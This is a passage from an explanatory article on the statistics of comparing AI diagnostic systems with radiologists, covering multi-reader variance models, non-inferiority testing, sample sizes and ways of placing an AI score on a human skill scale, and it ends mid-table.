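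Mastrianni and colleagues wanted these curves to model what happens when AI removes some scans before a radiologist sees them, not to compare AI with radiologists. The curves would have a second weakness in such a comparison, because a point that averages several radiologists already lies below the radiologists' own curves. They did not need this assumption for a third data set, from the Netherlands, because 12 radiologists there gave each mammogram a score from 0 to 100 as well as a yes-or-no decision. For that data set, they used one radiologist close to the median instead of averaging all 12.

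### Summary curves with few readers

A summary curve also assumes a particular shape. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's version uses a proportional hazards model, in which sensitivity equals the false positive rate raised to a power θ and the area under the curve is 1/(1 + θ). This formula gives an AUC of 0.95 when fitted to the eager reader alone and 0.87 when fitted to the reluctant reader alone, although both have an AUC of 0.92 under the bell-curve model. The errors partly cancel when a study includes both eager and reluctant readers, but they would not if every reader had a strict threshold. That could happen in the hip-fracture study, which counted only "definitely fracture" as positive and treated "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as negative.

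Hamza and colleagues point out that when each study (or reader) supplies only one point, the data can't show whether the points differ because of thresholds, skill or both. The same fitted model can yield at least five reasonable lines, which can produce very different curves. Each curve is the true overall curve only under its own untestable assumption about how skill and threshold are related. For example, if weaker readers tend to call more scans positive, the fitted curve may partly describe that tendency instead of the trade-off any one reader faces.

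The problem is smaller when each reader supplies more than one point. Doctors often do this naturally when they sort patients into those who need treatment, another scan or nothing. Readers in the hip-fracture study chose among four such categories, which the main analysis reduced to two. A model like the one Hamza and colleagues propose could use all three cut-offs between the categories, and readers would not have to give confidence scores.

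Small groups make the curve very uncertain. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* combined four studies in which 13 clinicians looked for a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Their summary AUC was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.00, which ranges from worse than guessing to perfect. In ordinary meta-analysis, *Analysis of biomarkers in speculative CNS-enriched extracellular vesicles for parkinsonian disorders* did not model sensitivity and specificity together when it had three studies or fewer. By that rule, each of the seven studies with only two readers in Zhao and colleagues' review of AI-assisted cancer reading would be too small for a summary curve.

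Oakden-Rayner acknowledges that summary curves still underestimated accuracy in some simulations, though he considers them far better than averaging sensitivity and specificity separately. He also acknowledges that the method treats readers like separate studies with separate patients. Readers in one study usually see the same cases, so the method understates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. With two or three readers, the safest presentation is to plot each reader's operating point on the same graph as the AI system's curve and report no average.

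## Testing whether an AI system differs from a group of readers

Even when researchers summarise the human readers' results fairly, an AI system can score higher by chance. Other scans might have suited the system less well, and other radiologists might have done better. A statistical test has to allow for both possibilities, because a claim such as "the system outperforms trainees" is about trainees and patients in general, not just those in the study.

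### Which readers and which cases

Reader variance is the uncertainty from having sampled these particular readers, and case variance is the uncertainty from having sampled these particular cases. Statisticians call readers or cases "random" when an analysis treats them as a sample from a larger group, and "fixed" when it treats them as the only ones of interest. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Stephen Hillis and Kevin Schartz (2018) describe what each choice allows a researcher to conclude.

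| Readers | Cases | The conclusion applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Similar readers and similar patients |
| Fixed | Random | These readers, with similar patients |
| Random | Fixed | Similar readers, on these scans only |

Many comparisons with AI treat readers as fixed. *FOCUS* (2026) tested a system that diagnoses brain tissue during surgery against the average of six readers. The researchers calculated the difference between the system and that average on each case, then repeatedly reversed the sign of randomly chosen differences to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Every repetition uses the same six readers, so the test accounts for variation among patients but not among readers.

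Comparing a system with one reader at a time has the same limit. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) tested general-purpose models and three board-certified radiologists on mammograms, and compared the AUCs of individual readers. The analysis accounted for the similarity between two breasts of the same woman. A model that outperformed all three radiologists in such a test might not outperform radiologists in general.

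Testing readers one by one also makes false findings more likely. A study that compares four models with three radiologists makes 12 comparisons. If no true differences existed and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level would be 46%. *FOCUS* used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

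A fixed-reader analysis is reasonable when the claim covers only the readers studied. *Improved diagnostic performance of plain radiography for cervical ossification*, a study of neck X-rays, treated readers as fixed when comparing its AI system with each radiologist and as random when comparing it with their average. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general. With fewer, they suggest a fixed-reader analysis as a first step. They also ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions cover, which they say studies too often omit.

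### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The standard way to treat both readers and cases as random comes from Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette, who published it in 1995 for comparing two or more tests, such as reading with and without software:

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the score, usually an AUC, of reader j using test i. μ is the overall average, and τᵢ is the effect of test i. Rⱼ is how far reader j is above or below the average reader, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less test i helps reader j than it helps the average reader. εᵢⱼ is the error from the choice of cases and the reader's inconsistency.

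Ordinary analysis of variance assumes that errors are independent. That assumption fails when everyone reads the same scans, because a batch with many subtle cancers lowers everyone's score. The model therefore includes the variance of a single score, Var, and three covariances, which measure how much two scores rise and fall together as the cases change.

| Covariance | Reader | Test |
|---|---|---|
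| Cov1 | Same | Different |
| Cov2 | Different | Same |
| Cov3 | Different | Different |

Researchers normally have just one set of cases, so they can't see how the scores vary from set to set. They usually estimate these quantities with the jackknife, by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every score.

An older method, published by Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz in 1992, also leaves out each of the K cases in turn, but it converts the results into a "pseudovalue" for every reader and case. The pseudovalue is K times the full score minus K − 1 times the score without that case. The method then runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues as if they were independent measurements. The two methods are equivalent when every reader reads every case with every test and both methods use the jackknife and the same way of estimating the AUC. In his textbook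 chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Dev Chakraborty prefers the later method because it works for any score, whereas the justification for pseudovalues holds only for the AUC calculated directly from the ratings.

The original version of the Obuchowski-Rockette test was far too cautious. Chakraborty ran it on 2,000 simulated studies in which the two diagnostic tests being compared were equally good. It should have found a false difference in about 100 of them (5%), but it found none. Hillis then proposed a new formula for the degrees of freedom, which determine how wide a confidence interval must be when there are few readers. With that formula, the test found false differences the intended 5% of the time.

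Statisticians usually check multi-reader methods of analysis with a simulation model that Roe and Metz published in 1997. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, points out that the simulated tests had the same average AUC but differed in other ways, and shows how to simulate tests that are truly identical.

### One AI system against several readers

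An AI system reading alone does not fit this design easily, because the radiologists read each scan only once and the system is a single extra reader. Chakraborty's *Standalone CAD* (computer-aided detection) solves this by analyzing the difference between each radiologist and the system. The method, which Chakraborty calls one-treatment random-reader random-case analysis, uses formulas that Hillis developed for comparing one group of readers with a fixed number.

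Suppose that a system has an AUC of 0.91 and four readers have AUCs of 0.944, 0.848, 0.816 and 0.752 on the same cases. The differences, system minus reader, are −0.034, 0.062, 0.094 and 0.158. Their mean is 0.07 in the system's favour. The next quantity is the mean square between readers, MS, which is the variance of the J differences dⱼ around their mean d̄:

MS = Σ(dⱼ − d̄)²/(J − 1) = 0.0192/3 = 0.0064

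This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08 between readers. Subtracting the same system score from each reader's score does not change the spread, so MS would be the same without the AI system.

The system does affect Cov2. To estimate it, the researcher leaves out case k, recalculates all four differences, and repeats this for every case. For each pair of readers j and j′, the covariance is

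[(K − 1)/K] × Σₖ (dⱼ₍ₖ₎ − d̄ⱼ)(dⱼ′₍ₖ₎ − d̄ⱼ′)

where dⱼ₍ₖ₎ is reader j's difference without case k and d̄ⱼ is its average over all the cases left out. Cov2 is the mean over all pairs of different readers. Suppose that it is 0.0009. Then the variance of the mean difference is

MS/J + Cov2 = 0.0064/4 + 0.0009 = 0.0025

and the standard error is the square root, 0.05. If the estimate of Cov2 is negative, the formula uses zero instead. The degrees of freedom are

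df = (MS + J × Cov2)²/[MS²/(J − 1)] = 0.0100²/(0.0064²/3) = 7.3

With 7.3 degrees of freedom, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.34 standard errors, or about 0.12, on each side of the mean. The interval for the system's lead of 0.07 therefore runs from −0.05 to 0.19, so the data are consistent with the system being slightly worse than the average reader or much better.

The system's score of 0.91 would have been different on other cases. Subtracting it from each reader's score before the analysis includes this variation in Cov2. Testing whether the readers' average differs from 0.91 would be simpler, but it would leave the variation out by treating the system's score as a known constant.

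The table shows how the interval changes with the number of readers and when the analysis ignores one source of random variation. With readers fixed, the variance is [Var + (J − 1) × Cov2]/J, with Var assumed to be 0.0015 in the example. With cases fixed, the variance is MS/J.

| Readers | Standard error, both random | Interval, both random | Interval, readers fixed | Interval, cases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
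| 4 | 0.050 | ±0.117 | ±0.064 | ±0.127 |
| 10 | 0.039 | ±0.079 | ±0.061 | ±0.057 |
| 20 | 0.035 | ±0.069 | ±0.060 | ±0.037 |
| 100 | 0.031 | ±0.061 | ±0.059 | ±0.016 |

With four readers, the lead of 0.07 would be significant in an analysis that ignores reader variance, although it could easily have disappeared with four different readers. With ten readers, ignoring case variance would cause the same mistake. The interval for four readers is slightly wider with cases fixed than with both readers and cases random, because the fixed-case formula has only three degrees of freedom and so needs a larger multiple of the standard error.

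Going from four readers to 20 narrows the correct interval from ±0.12 to ±0.07, but going from 20 to 100 barely changes it. Adding readers reduces MS/J, because strong and weak readers cancel out, but it doesn't reduce Cov2. If the test set happens to contain several cancers that the system detects easily, the system's lead over every reader grows, and averaging over more readers doesn't remove this effect. In this example, the standard error can't fall below √0.0009, or 0.03, unless the researchers add cases. With four times as many cases of the same kind, Cov2 would fall to about a quarter of its value, and 20 readers would give an interval of slightly less than ±0.05.

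### The 2013 mammography data

Rianne Hupse and colleagues published an early comparison of mammography software with radiologists in 2013. Nine radiologists and the software read 200 cases, 80 of which had one malignant mass. Each reader rated every case from 0 to 100 and marked the most suspicious place. The main measure was the share of cancers that a reader rated above a threshold and located correctly, at a fixed false positive rate. The software was significantly worse than the radiologists at a false positive rate of 20% (p ≤ 0.001) but not at 5% (p = 0.17). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference.

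Hupse and colleagues used a t-test, which treats the radiologists as a sample but the cases as fixed. Chakraborty repeated this analysis on a similar data set from one of Hupse's co-authors, then ran a second analysis that treated both the radiologists and the cases as samples.

| Measure | Software | Radiologists' average | p, cases fixed | p, cases random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers located, 5% false positives | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
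| Cancers located, 20% false positives | 0.592 | 0.710 | 0.00015 | 0.042 |
| Cancers located, any false positive rate | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| AUC (ignores location) | 0.817 | 0.849 | 0.012 | 0.32 |

The AUC gap of 0.032 is significant when the analysis treats cases as fixed, which gives a standard error of 0.010. The correct standard error is 0.032, so the gap is far from significant. In the AUC row, MS is 0.00088 and Cov2 is 0.00092. With nine radiologists, the variance is 0.00010 + 0.00092, so the cases account for 90% of it. No number of additional radiologists reading these 200 cases would have made the gap significant.

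At a false positive rate of 20%, all nine radiologists did better than the software, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81 against 0.59. The nine comparisons all use the same 80 cancers, so they are not independent, and the p-value is only just below 0.05. The result also depends on whether the measure takes location into account, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the scores.

In 2016, Thijs Kooi and colleagues used ordinary software to account for case variance when comparing a system with four radiologists on 398 regions of mammograms. They copied the system's ratings four times so that the software could treat it as a second test with four "readers". Chakraborty found that this approach gives exactly the same p-value as the one-treatment method. But on the Hupse data it gave a variance of zero between radiologists, although their performance clearly differed, and some of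 its covariances were wrong. Chakraborty therefore warns against using such output to plan the size of a later study.

### Sixteen thousand findings from 50 animals

A veterinary radiology study shows how badly an analysis can go wrong when it treats every answer as independent. Ndiaye and colleagues compared commercial AI software with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-ray studies of 40 dogs and 10 cats. They counted each normal or abnormal finding as a separate data point, for a total of over 16,000, and compared the readers with a z-test for proportions. They concluded that the software performed almost as well as the best radiologist.

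In a commentary on that study, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) object that the z-test assumes independent observations, but the study's findings cluster by animal and by radiologist. The same abnormality in the same dog may appear several times in the data because several radiologists judged it. They conclude that the study probably overstated the statistical significance of its results.

By a standard formula, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the z-test assumes, where m is the number of findings per animal and ρ is the correlation between any two findings from the same animal. Here m is about 320. The actual correlation is unknown, but if it were only 0.05, the 16,000 findings would carry as much information as about 940 independent ones, and the true standard error would be about four times the z-test's.

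Ndiaye and colleagues found no significant difference between the software and the best radiologist on one measure (p ≈ 0.08) and treated the two as equivalent. Joslyn and colleagues reply that, with 50 cases, this result could reflect a lack of statistical power. The criticism of the z-test strengthens this point, because if the test understated the uncertainty, the correct interval is wider and is compatible with a larger true gap between the software and the best radiologist.

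The commentary also criticises the reference standard, which was the majority opinion of the radiologists and the software, so the software's answers were judged partly against themselves. High accuracy was also easy to reach because 84% of the findings were normal. The software's sensitivity was only 69%. A better statistical test would not have fixed these problems.

### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

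A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Hillis and Schartz give an example in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on MRI scans from 114 patients, displayed in two ways. The radiologists' average AUC was 0.044 higher with one display (p = 0.0517), with a confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.088. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, we can't tell from this study whether the displays differ enough to matter.

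In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists read 258 examinations with and without software, and treated both readers and cases as random. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9% (p = 0.061), which the paper reports as no significant change. These results imply a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 10 points for the increase, so they are weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same, although the study was large enough to detect the change in AUC that the researchers had planned for.

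To show that a system is about as good as radiologists, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before the study, they set a margin M, the largest loss of performance they would accept. The system is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the difference in performance (system minus readers) lies above −M. In the worked example, the system leads by 0.07, but whether the study shows non-inferiority with a margin of 0.03 depends on the number of readers.

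| Readers | Interval for the system's lead | Non-inferior? | Better than the readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.047 to 0.187 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 10 | −0.009 to 0.149 | Yes | Not shown |
| 20 | 0.001 to 0.139 | Yes | Yes, barely |

With only four readers, a system can score well above the average reader and still fail a non-inferiority test, because the sample is too small to rule out a loss of more than 0.03. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) tested for both superiority and non-inferiority using the Obuchowski-Rockette framework with Hillis's corrections.

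The non-inferiority margin is a medical judgement, and it can hide large differences in accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with the decisions of the first human reader, using 39 months of data to establish the correct answers. Before the study began, the team set a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, which it describes as stringent compared with earlier screening research. Its variance estimate accounted for similarity among mammograms read by the same person. The team planned to test for superiority only after showing non-inferiority, an order that needs no further correction for multiple tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the same margin and order of tests to compare screening by a human and an AI second reader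 with screening by two human readers.

Suppose that 100,000 women are screened and 400 of them have cancer. A five-point drop in sensitivity would mean 20 more missed cancers, and the same drop in specificity would mean nearly 5,000 more healthy women recalled. With a non-inferiority margin of five points, a system could lose almost that much on both measures and still be non-inferior, although only a very large study could show it. The confidence interval is therefore more informative than the word "non-inferior".

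Showing that two readers are similar requires many cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) aimed to show that a software model could stand in for people when judging MRI quality. The study calculated that it would need at least 640 cases for each test condition, with four human readers each reading a different 160.

### Planning how many readers and cases

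Hillis and Schartz's free program calculates how many readers and cases a comparison of two tests needs. The researcher enters the variances and covariances from a pilot study, the smallest difference worth detecting and the desired power, which is the probability of detecting that difference if it exists. Hillis and Schartz used the aorta study as the pilot and set the power at 80% and the AUC difference at 0.05.

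| Readers | Readers random? | Cases random? | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 213 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | 170 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | 134 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 126 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 166 |

A study with three readers would need more than 2,000 cases, and some published studies have only two readers. The analyses in the last two rows need fewer cases because they support narrower conclusions. The number of cases still matters when cases are treated as fixed, because a reader's own inconsistency averages out over more scans.

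Comparing two groups of people, such as residents and specialists, is harder than comparing two displays because each person belongs to only one group and cannot serve as their own comparison. Using the same pilot data, Hillis and Schartz found that such a study needs ten readers in each group and 135 cases, whereas eight readers in total would be enough if each used both displays.

Non-inferiority studies need no fewer readers than studies designed to detect a difference. A team that expects its system to outperform the readers by 0.02 and sets a margin of 0.03 needs essentially as many readers as a team trying to detect a difference of 0.05.

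For an AI system reading alone, a researcher can use MS/J + Cov2 directly. A study with a good number of readers has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. With 20 readers, the study in the worked example could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more.

### Models that give different answers each time

Chakraborty's method treats the system's score on a given set of cases as fixed. Repeated runs of the same detection software can differ slightly, but Chakraborty argues that this variation is much smaller than the differences between radiologists. General-purpose models are less predictable because they usually generate text partly at random, so the same scan and question can produce different diagnoses.

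Suppose a model reads 100 scans. It always gets 25 right and 25 wrong, and it gets each of the other 50 right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 50%, but the randomness in those 50 answers gives its score on a single run a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Two runs on the same scans would typically differ by about five points. If a researcher ran the model five times and reported the best run, the reported score would be about four points too high on average.

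Averaging the runs reduces this noise. Including the uncertainty from the choice of scans, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run and 3.9 for the average of five. More runs can't bring it below 3.5, because all of them use the same 100 scans.

If a model's answers vary randomly and independently from scan to scan, the jackknife already includes this noise. The noise is part of Cov2 because the same run enters every reader's difference. But researchers can't tell from a single run how much of Cov2 comes from the model's randomness and how much from the choice of cases. Similarly, Hillis and Schartz note that researchers can't estimate a reader's own inconsistency unless the reader interprets the same cases again after enough time to forget them. The jackknife doesn't capture anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as a change of prompt or an unannounced update to the model. Measuring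 those effects requires runs under each condition.

Researchers should not count five runs of one model as five AI readers. The runs share the model's strengths and weaknesses, so they give no information about how other models would do, and counting them separately would make the uncertainty look too small. Researchers can test a majority vote over five runs, but that is a different system from the model answering once, and a hospital would have to use the same majority vote to get the same accuracy.

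## Expressing an AI score as a position on the human scale

A statistical test can show that an AI system's score differs from the readers' average, but not whether the system performs like a first-year resident or a subspecialist. Researchers have several methods for converting a score into a position on the scale of human skill, and these can give quite different positions for the same score.

### Rank and percentile

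The simplest way to place an AI score on the human scale is to rank it among the readers in the study. Suppose an AI system outscores all four readers. If it were just another member of their group, it would come first one time in five by chance.

Testing several AI systems makes it even easier for one of them to come first. *ReXVQA* (2025) compares at least six models with three radiologists on 200 chest X-rays. The best model, MedGemma, scored 83.8%, and the radiologists scored 77.3%, 69.7% and 65.7%. If six models and three radiologists were equally able, a model would come first two-thirds of the time.

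A system's percentile is the share of readers who score below it. MedGemma beat all three radiologists in the study, but with so few readers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar radiologists it would beat on those X-rays runs from 29% to 100%. If it had beaten all of 26 readers, the lower limit would be 87%.

An AI tool's rank among human readers is unstable when the test has few cases, however many readers take part. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) compares a commercial AI tool with 26 radiologists who had passed the real British examination in the previous year, using ten mock examinations of 30 X-rays each. Counting only the X-rays the tool was designed to read, it came first of 27 in the eighth examination, ninth in another, 18th in two and 23rd or lower in the other six.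 A study that used only the eighth examination could have reported that AI beat all 26 radiologists. Over all ten, the tool came 26th, or last when the researchers marked the X-rays it could not read as wrong. These results describe a 2022 product, but the instability would affect any system.

### The PERFORMS comparisons

PERFORMS, the British self-assessment scheme for mammogram readers, can supply hundreds of readers to compare an AI with. Chen, Taib and Darker (2023), in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, ran a commercial system on two PERFORMS sets, totalling 120 cases, that 552 people had already read. These people were 68% of the readers in the national screening programme, according to *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They were 315 board-certified radiologists, 206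 radiographers and 31 breast clinicians.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average human reader | 90% | 76% |
| AI system, developer's threshold | 84% | 89% |
| AI system, thresholds matched to the readers | 91% | 77% |

The system's AUC was 0.93 and the readers' was 0.88, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.15). Chen and colleagues could not show equivalence either, because the test sets were too small. With 552 readers, the choice of readers adds almost no uncertainty, so the system's rank on these 120 cases is nearly exact. The rank could change with a different 120 cases, because only 70 of the 240 breasts had cancer.

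*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a later study funded by the system's manufacturer, compared a version of the same system with 1,258 readers using ten test sets. The system's AUC was 0.942 and the average reader's was 0.878, and this time the difference was significant. The published standard deviation of 0.029 is the spread between the ten test sets' averages, not between readers, so it can't be used to calculate the system's percentile among readers. Treating it as the spread between readers would put the system 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, or at about the 99th percentile on a bell curve, but that result would be invalid.

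The gap in AUC may also be partly artificial. The readers rated each breast from 1 to 5, and the researchers joined the resulting points with straight lines, which fall below a smooth curve and so lower the AUC. The system's scores ran from 0 to 100, so this lowered its AUC much less. When the researchers matched the system's specificity to the readers' average, its sensitivity was 92.1% against the readers' 87.5% (P = 0.051), though the readers' average has the same weakness as any averaged operating point. The researchers left out 117 trainees, so the result shows where the system stands among qualified screening readers but not how it compares with trainees.

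An AI system's position on the human scale can differ between measures even when the readers and cases are the same. In *Evaluation of a digital breast tomosynthesis cancer detection AI algorithm*, Partridge, James and colleagues (2026) compared another commercial system with 88 readers on 75 cases. Its AUC was 0.935 and the median reader's was 0.934, placing it in the middle of the group. At the manufacturer's threshold, its sensitivity was 97.4% against a median of 92.1%, and its specificity was 71.4% against 88.4%. A hospital using that threshold would find that the system flagged far more women for recall than the typical reader.

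Choosing an AI system's threshold on the same cases used to test it can raise its percentile among human readers. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, placed their own system at the 68th percentile for sensitivity and the 54th for specificity among 35 readers. They had picked the threshold that worked best on the 30 mammograms used for the comparison, and they acknowledge that this may overstate performance. Only ten of the mammograms showed cancer, so one more miss would have cut the system's sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

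A percentile also leaves open which percentile is good enough. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) points out that people expect AI to match the average radiologist, which many practising radiologists do not. The article considers it fair to compare AI with a representative group of radiologists, but not with particular individuals.

### Fraction of the gap between trainees and specialists

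Another method measures how far the system has travelled from the trainees' average to the specialists':

f = (AI score − trainees' average)/(specialists' average − trainees' average)

A system that scores the same as the trainees has f = 0, and one that scores the same as the specialists has f = 1. In the VersaMammo study by Huang and colleagues, the juniors averaged 36.47%, the seniors 51.10% and the system 52.94%, so the system's f was (52.94 − 36.47)/(51.10 − 36.47) = 1.13. The middle group of readers had f = 0.66. The study had only two readers at each level, and the system's f would have been 0.96 if the seniors had averaged 2.5 percentage points more.

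The fraction f is least stable when trainees and specialists have similar average scores. Suppose trainees average 70%, specialists 76% and the system 74%, so that f = 0.67. With different readers, each group's average might shift by up to three points. Averages of 71% for trainees and 73% for specialists would make f = 1.5, while 73% and 77% would make it 0.25.

The system's position also depends on the scale used. If trainees score 80%, the system 95% and specialists 98%, the system is 83% of the way from trainees to specialists in accuracy. In log-odds, which stretch the scale near 100%, it is 62% of the way. Both figures are correct, but the second better reflects that the system makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the specialists.

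The mix of cases can even change the sign of f. In the earlier invented example, f is −0.25 on the test set of mostly easy scans and 0.61 on the test set of mostly rare diseases.

### Experience equivalents

A statement such as "as accurate as a resident after 200 cases" comes from running a learning curve backwards. For the Thurstone curve, with starting accuracy S, ceiling C and half-way point h, the amount of practice that corresponds to an accuracy A is

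n = h × (A − S)/(C − A)

The curve that Pusic and colleagues fitted to residents and fellows reading children's ankle X-rays had S = 0.467, C = 0.837 and h = 45 X-rays. The table compares it with the power law they fitted to the same people.

| AI system's accuracy | Equivalent practice, Thurstone curve | Equivalent practice, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77 X-rays | 83 X-rays |
| 78% | 247 | 212 |
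| 80% | 405 | 263 |
| 82% | 934 | 326 |
| 84% | None | 401 |

The two curves agree at 70% accuracy, where people are still improving quickly. At 82% they differ by a factor of almost three, and at 84% the Thurstone curve has no corresponding amount of practice because the average learner's curve levels off below that accuracy.

Measurement error in the score itself is an even bigger problem. A system that gets 78% of 234 X-rays right has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 83%. On the Thurstone curve, that interval corresponds to someone who has practised on between 106 and more than 4,000 X-rays. The true range is wider, because this one leaves out the uncertainty in the curve.

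The result also depends on which group's curve the researcher inverts. The medical students in the same exercise had a ceiling of 72% accuracy, so a system with 78% accuracy has no equivalent on their curve.

Among qualified readers, accuracy may change too little with experience for an AI score to be converted into years of experience. Lewis and colleagues compared trainees and radiologists with different lengths of experience on five measures. The only significant difference was in sensitivity, which was 72% for radiologists with up to ten years in their post and 53% for final-year trainees. A statement such as "equal to a radiologist with 15 years' experience" only makes sense if accuracy still rises between ten and 20 years, and the mammography studies found no such rise.

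### Item response theory

All these methods treat a test as a single lump of cases. Item response theory, which examiners use for school and professional tests, estimates how difficult each case is and how able each reader is at the same time. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a reader with ability θ gets a case of difficulty b right is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Reader ability and case difficulty are both measured in log-odds units, or logits. A reader whose ability equals a case's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The software estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that make the recorded right and wrong answers most likely, usually with the average difficulty set to zero.

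| Ability of the reader | Easy case (b = −2) | Medium case (b = 0) | Hard case (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

The model can compare people who read different cases if enough cases overlap to link them. A reader who gets 80% of cases with difficulty b = −1 right has an ability of −1 + ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.4, and one who gets 60% of cases with b = 1 right has an ability of 1 + ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.4. The second reader has the higher ability despite the lower score. In the ankle X-ray study, Boutis and colleagues estimated a difficulty of −0.58 for the median normal X-ray and 0.99 for the median abnormal one, so a reader's odds of a right answer were about five times higher on the normal one.

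The model assumes that a case that is hard for one reader is hard for everyone. Boutis and colleagues tested this across groups of participants and found that fewer than 1% of the X-rays behaved differently between groups. The assumption may not hold for an AI system. Suppose a test has 50 scans that are easier for people (b = −1) and 50 that are harder (b = 1), and a system gets 27% of the easier scans and 73% of the harder ones right. Its total is 50%, so the Rasch model gives it an ability of 0, the same as a person who gets 73% of the easier scans and 27% of the harder ones right. The system's ability would be −2 on a test with only the easier scans and 2 on a test with only the harder ones, so the estimate reflects the choice of test more than the system.

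It is still unclear how much the cases that are hard for real AI systems differ from those that are hard for people. Lewis and colleagues found that their system did poorly on seven mammograms and most people failed six, with one mammogram in both groups. We would expect about one shared case by chance. But with 30 cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation between AI and human difficulty.

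Larger studies find that the cancers human readers find difficult are partly the same ones AI systems find difficult. In the ten PERFORMS sets, the AI system failed to locate 13 of the 328 cancers. A median of 63% of the human readers also failed to locate each of those 13, compared with an average of 17% across all the cancers. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two models, one of them with the same design as the system Lewis and colleagues used. That model detected 83% of the cancers that two radiologists had missed in routine screening and 90% of the others.

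There is also evidence that AI and radiologists assess mammograms differently. Mastrianni and colleagues report a correlation between radiologists' and AI scores of only 0.29 for mammograms without cancer and 0.45 for those with cancer. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the median size was 9 mm for cancers that only the AI missed and 21 mm for cancers that only the human readers missed. The 26 cancers in that study were chosen because people and AI had disagreed about them, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

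Researchers can test the assumption before relying on it. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) first fits a model of human readers alone, then one in which people and the AI share a term for how detectable each item is, and then one that allows some further association between them. Conclusions that change from one model to the next depend on the assumption. Researchers can also estimate machine difficulty separately. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) does this for exam questions by treating a pool of language models as a class of students. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), on grading pupils' short answers, advises against using human difficulty to predict where language models will fail.

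### Rater equivalence

Resnick and colleagues propose comparing an AI system with a panel of people instead of one person. The system's rater equivalence is the smallest number of independent human raters whose combined judgement scores as well as the system. The calculation requires several people to answer every case.

For each panel size, the researcher randomly picks that many raters to form a benchmark panel and sets aside another rater, whose answers serve as the reference. The researcher combines the panel's answers on each case, scores the result against the reference, and repeats this with up to 200 random divisions of the raters. The average scores form a "power curve" that normally rises with panel size. The system's average score against the same set-aside raters falls somewhere along the curve, and the panel size at that point is the system's equivalence. An equivalence of 1.96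 means the system does as well as a panel with two raters on 96% of the cases and one on the rest.

The method of combining raters' answers has a large effect on how many raters a system appears to match. Resnick and colleagues tested how well Reddit votes predicted which of two pictures people would prefer. The votes were equivalent to 2.39 raters when the researchers combined the raters' answers in the statistically best way, and 11.41 when they used only the share of raters choosing each picture. A worse method lowers the panel's score, so the system matches a larger panel. As with experience equivalents, the estimate is also imprecise where the curve is flat, because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in the number of raters. A system that flagged personal attacks on Wikipedia was equivalent to 7.63 raters, with a wide confidence interval, although its score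 and the panels' scores were precise.

Resnick and colleagues also warn against the common practice of scoring a system against a panel's majority vote. Suppose that 60% of raters would call each comment in a set offensive, and a system always answers "offensive". It agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, but with the majority of a very large panel nearly 100% of the time, because the vote discards the minority's ratings. For matters of judgement, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Comparing a system's agreement with the majority to one person's agreement with another is also misleading, because the two are measured against different standards.

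Whether a patient has cancer is a matter of fact, so the correct answers should come from biopsy or follow-up, but a panel of readers can still be the benchmark. For example, each reader might be right on 80% of scans, with the panel deciding by majority vote.

| Readers on the panel | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if one scan in ten defeats every reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
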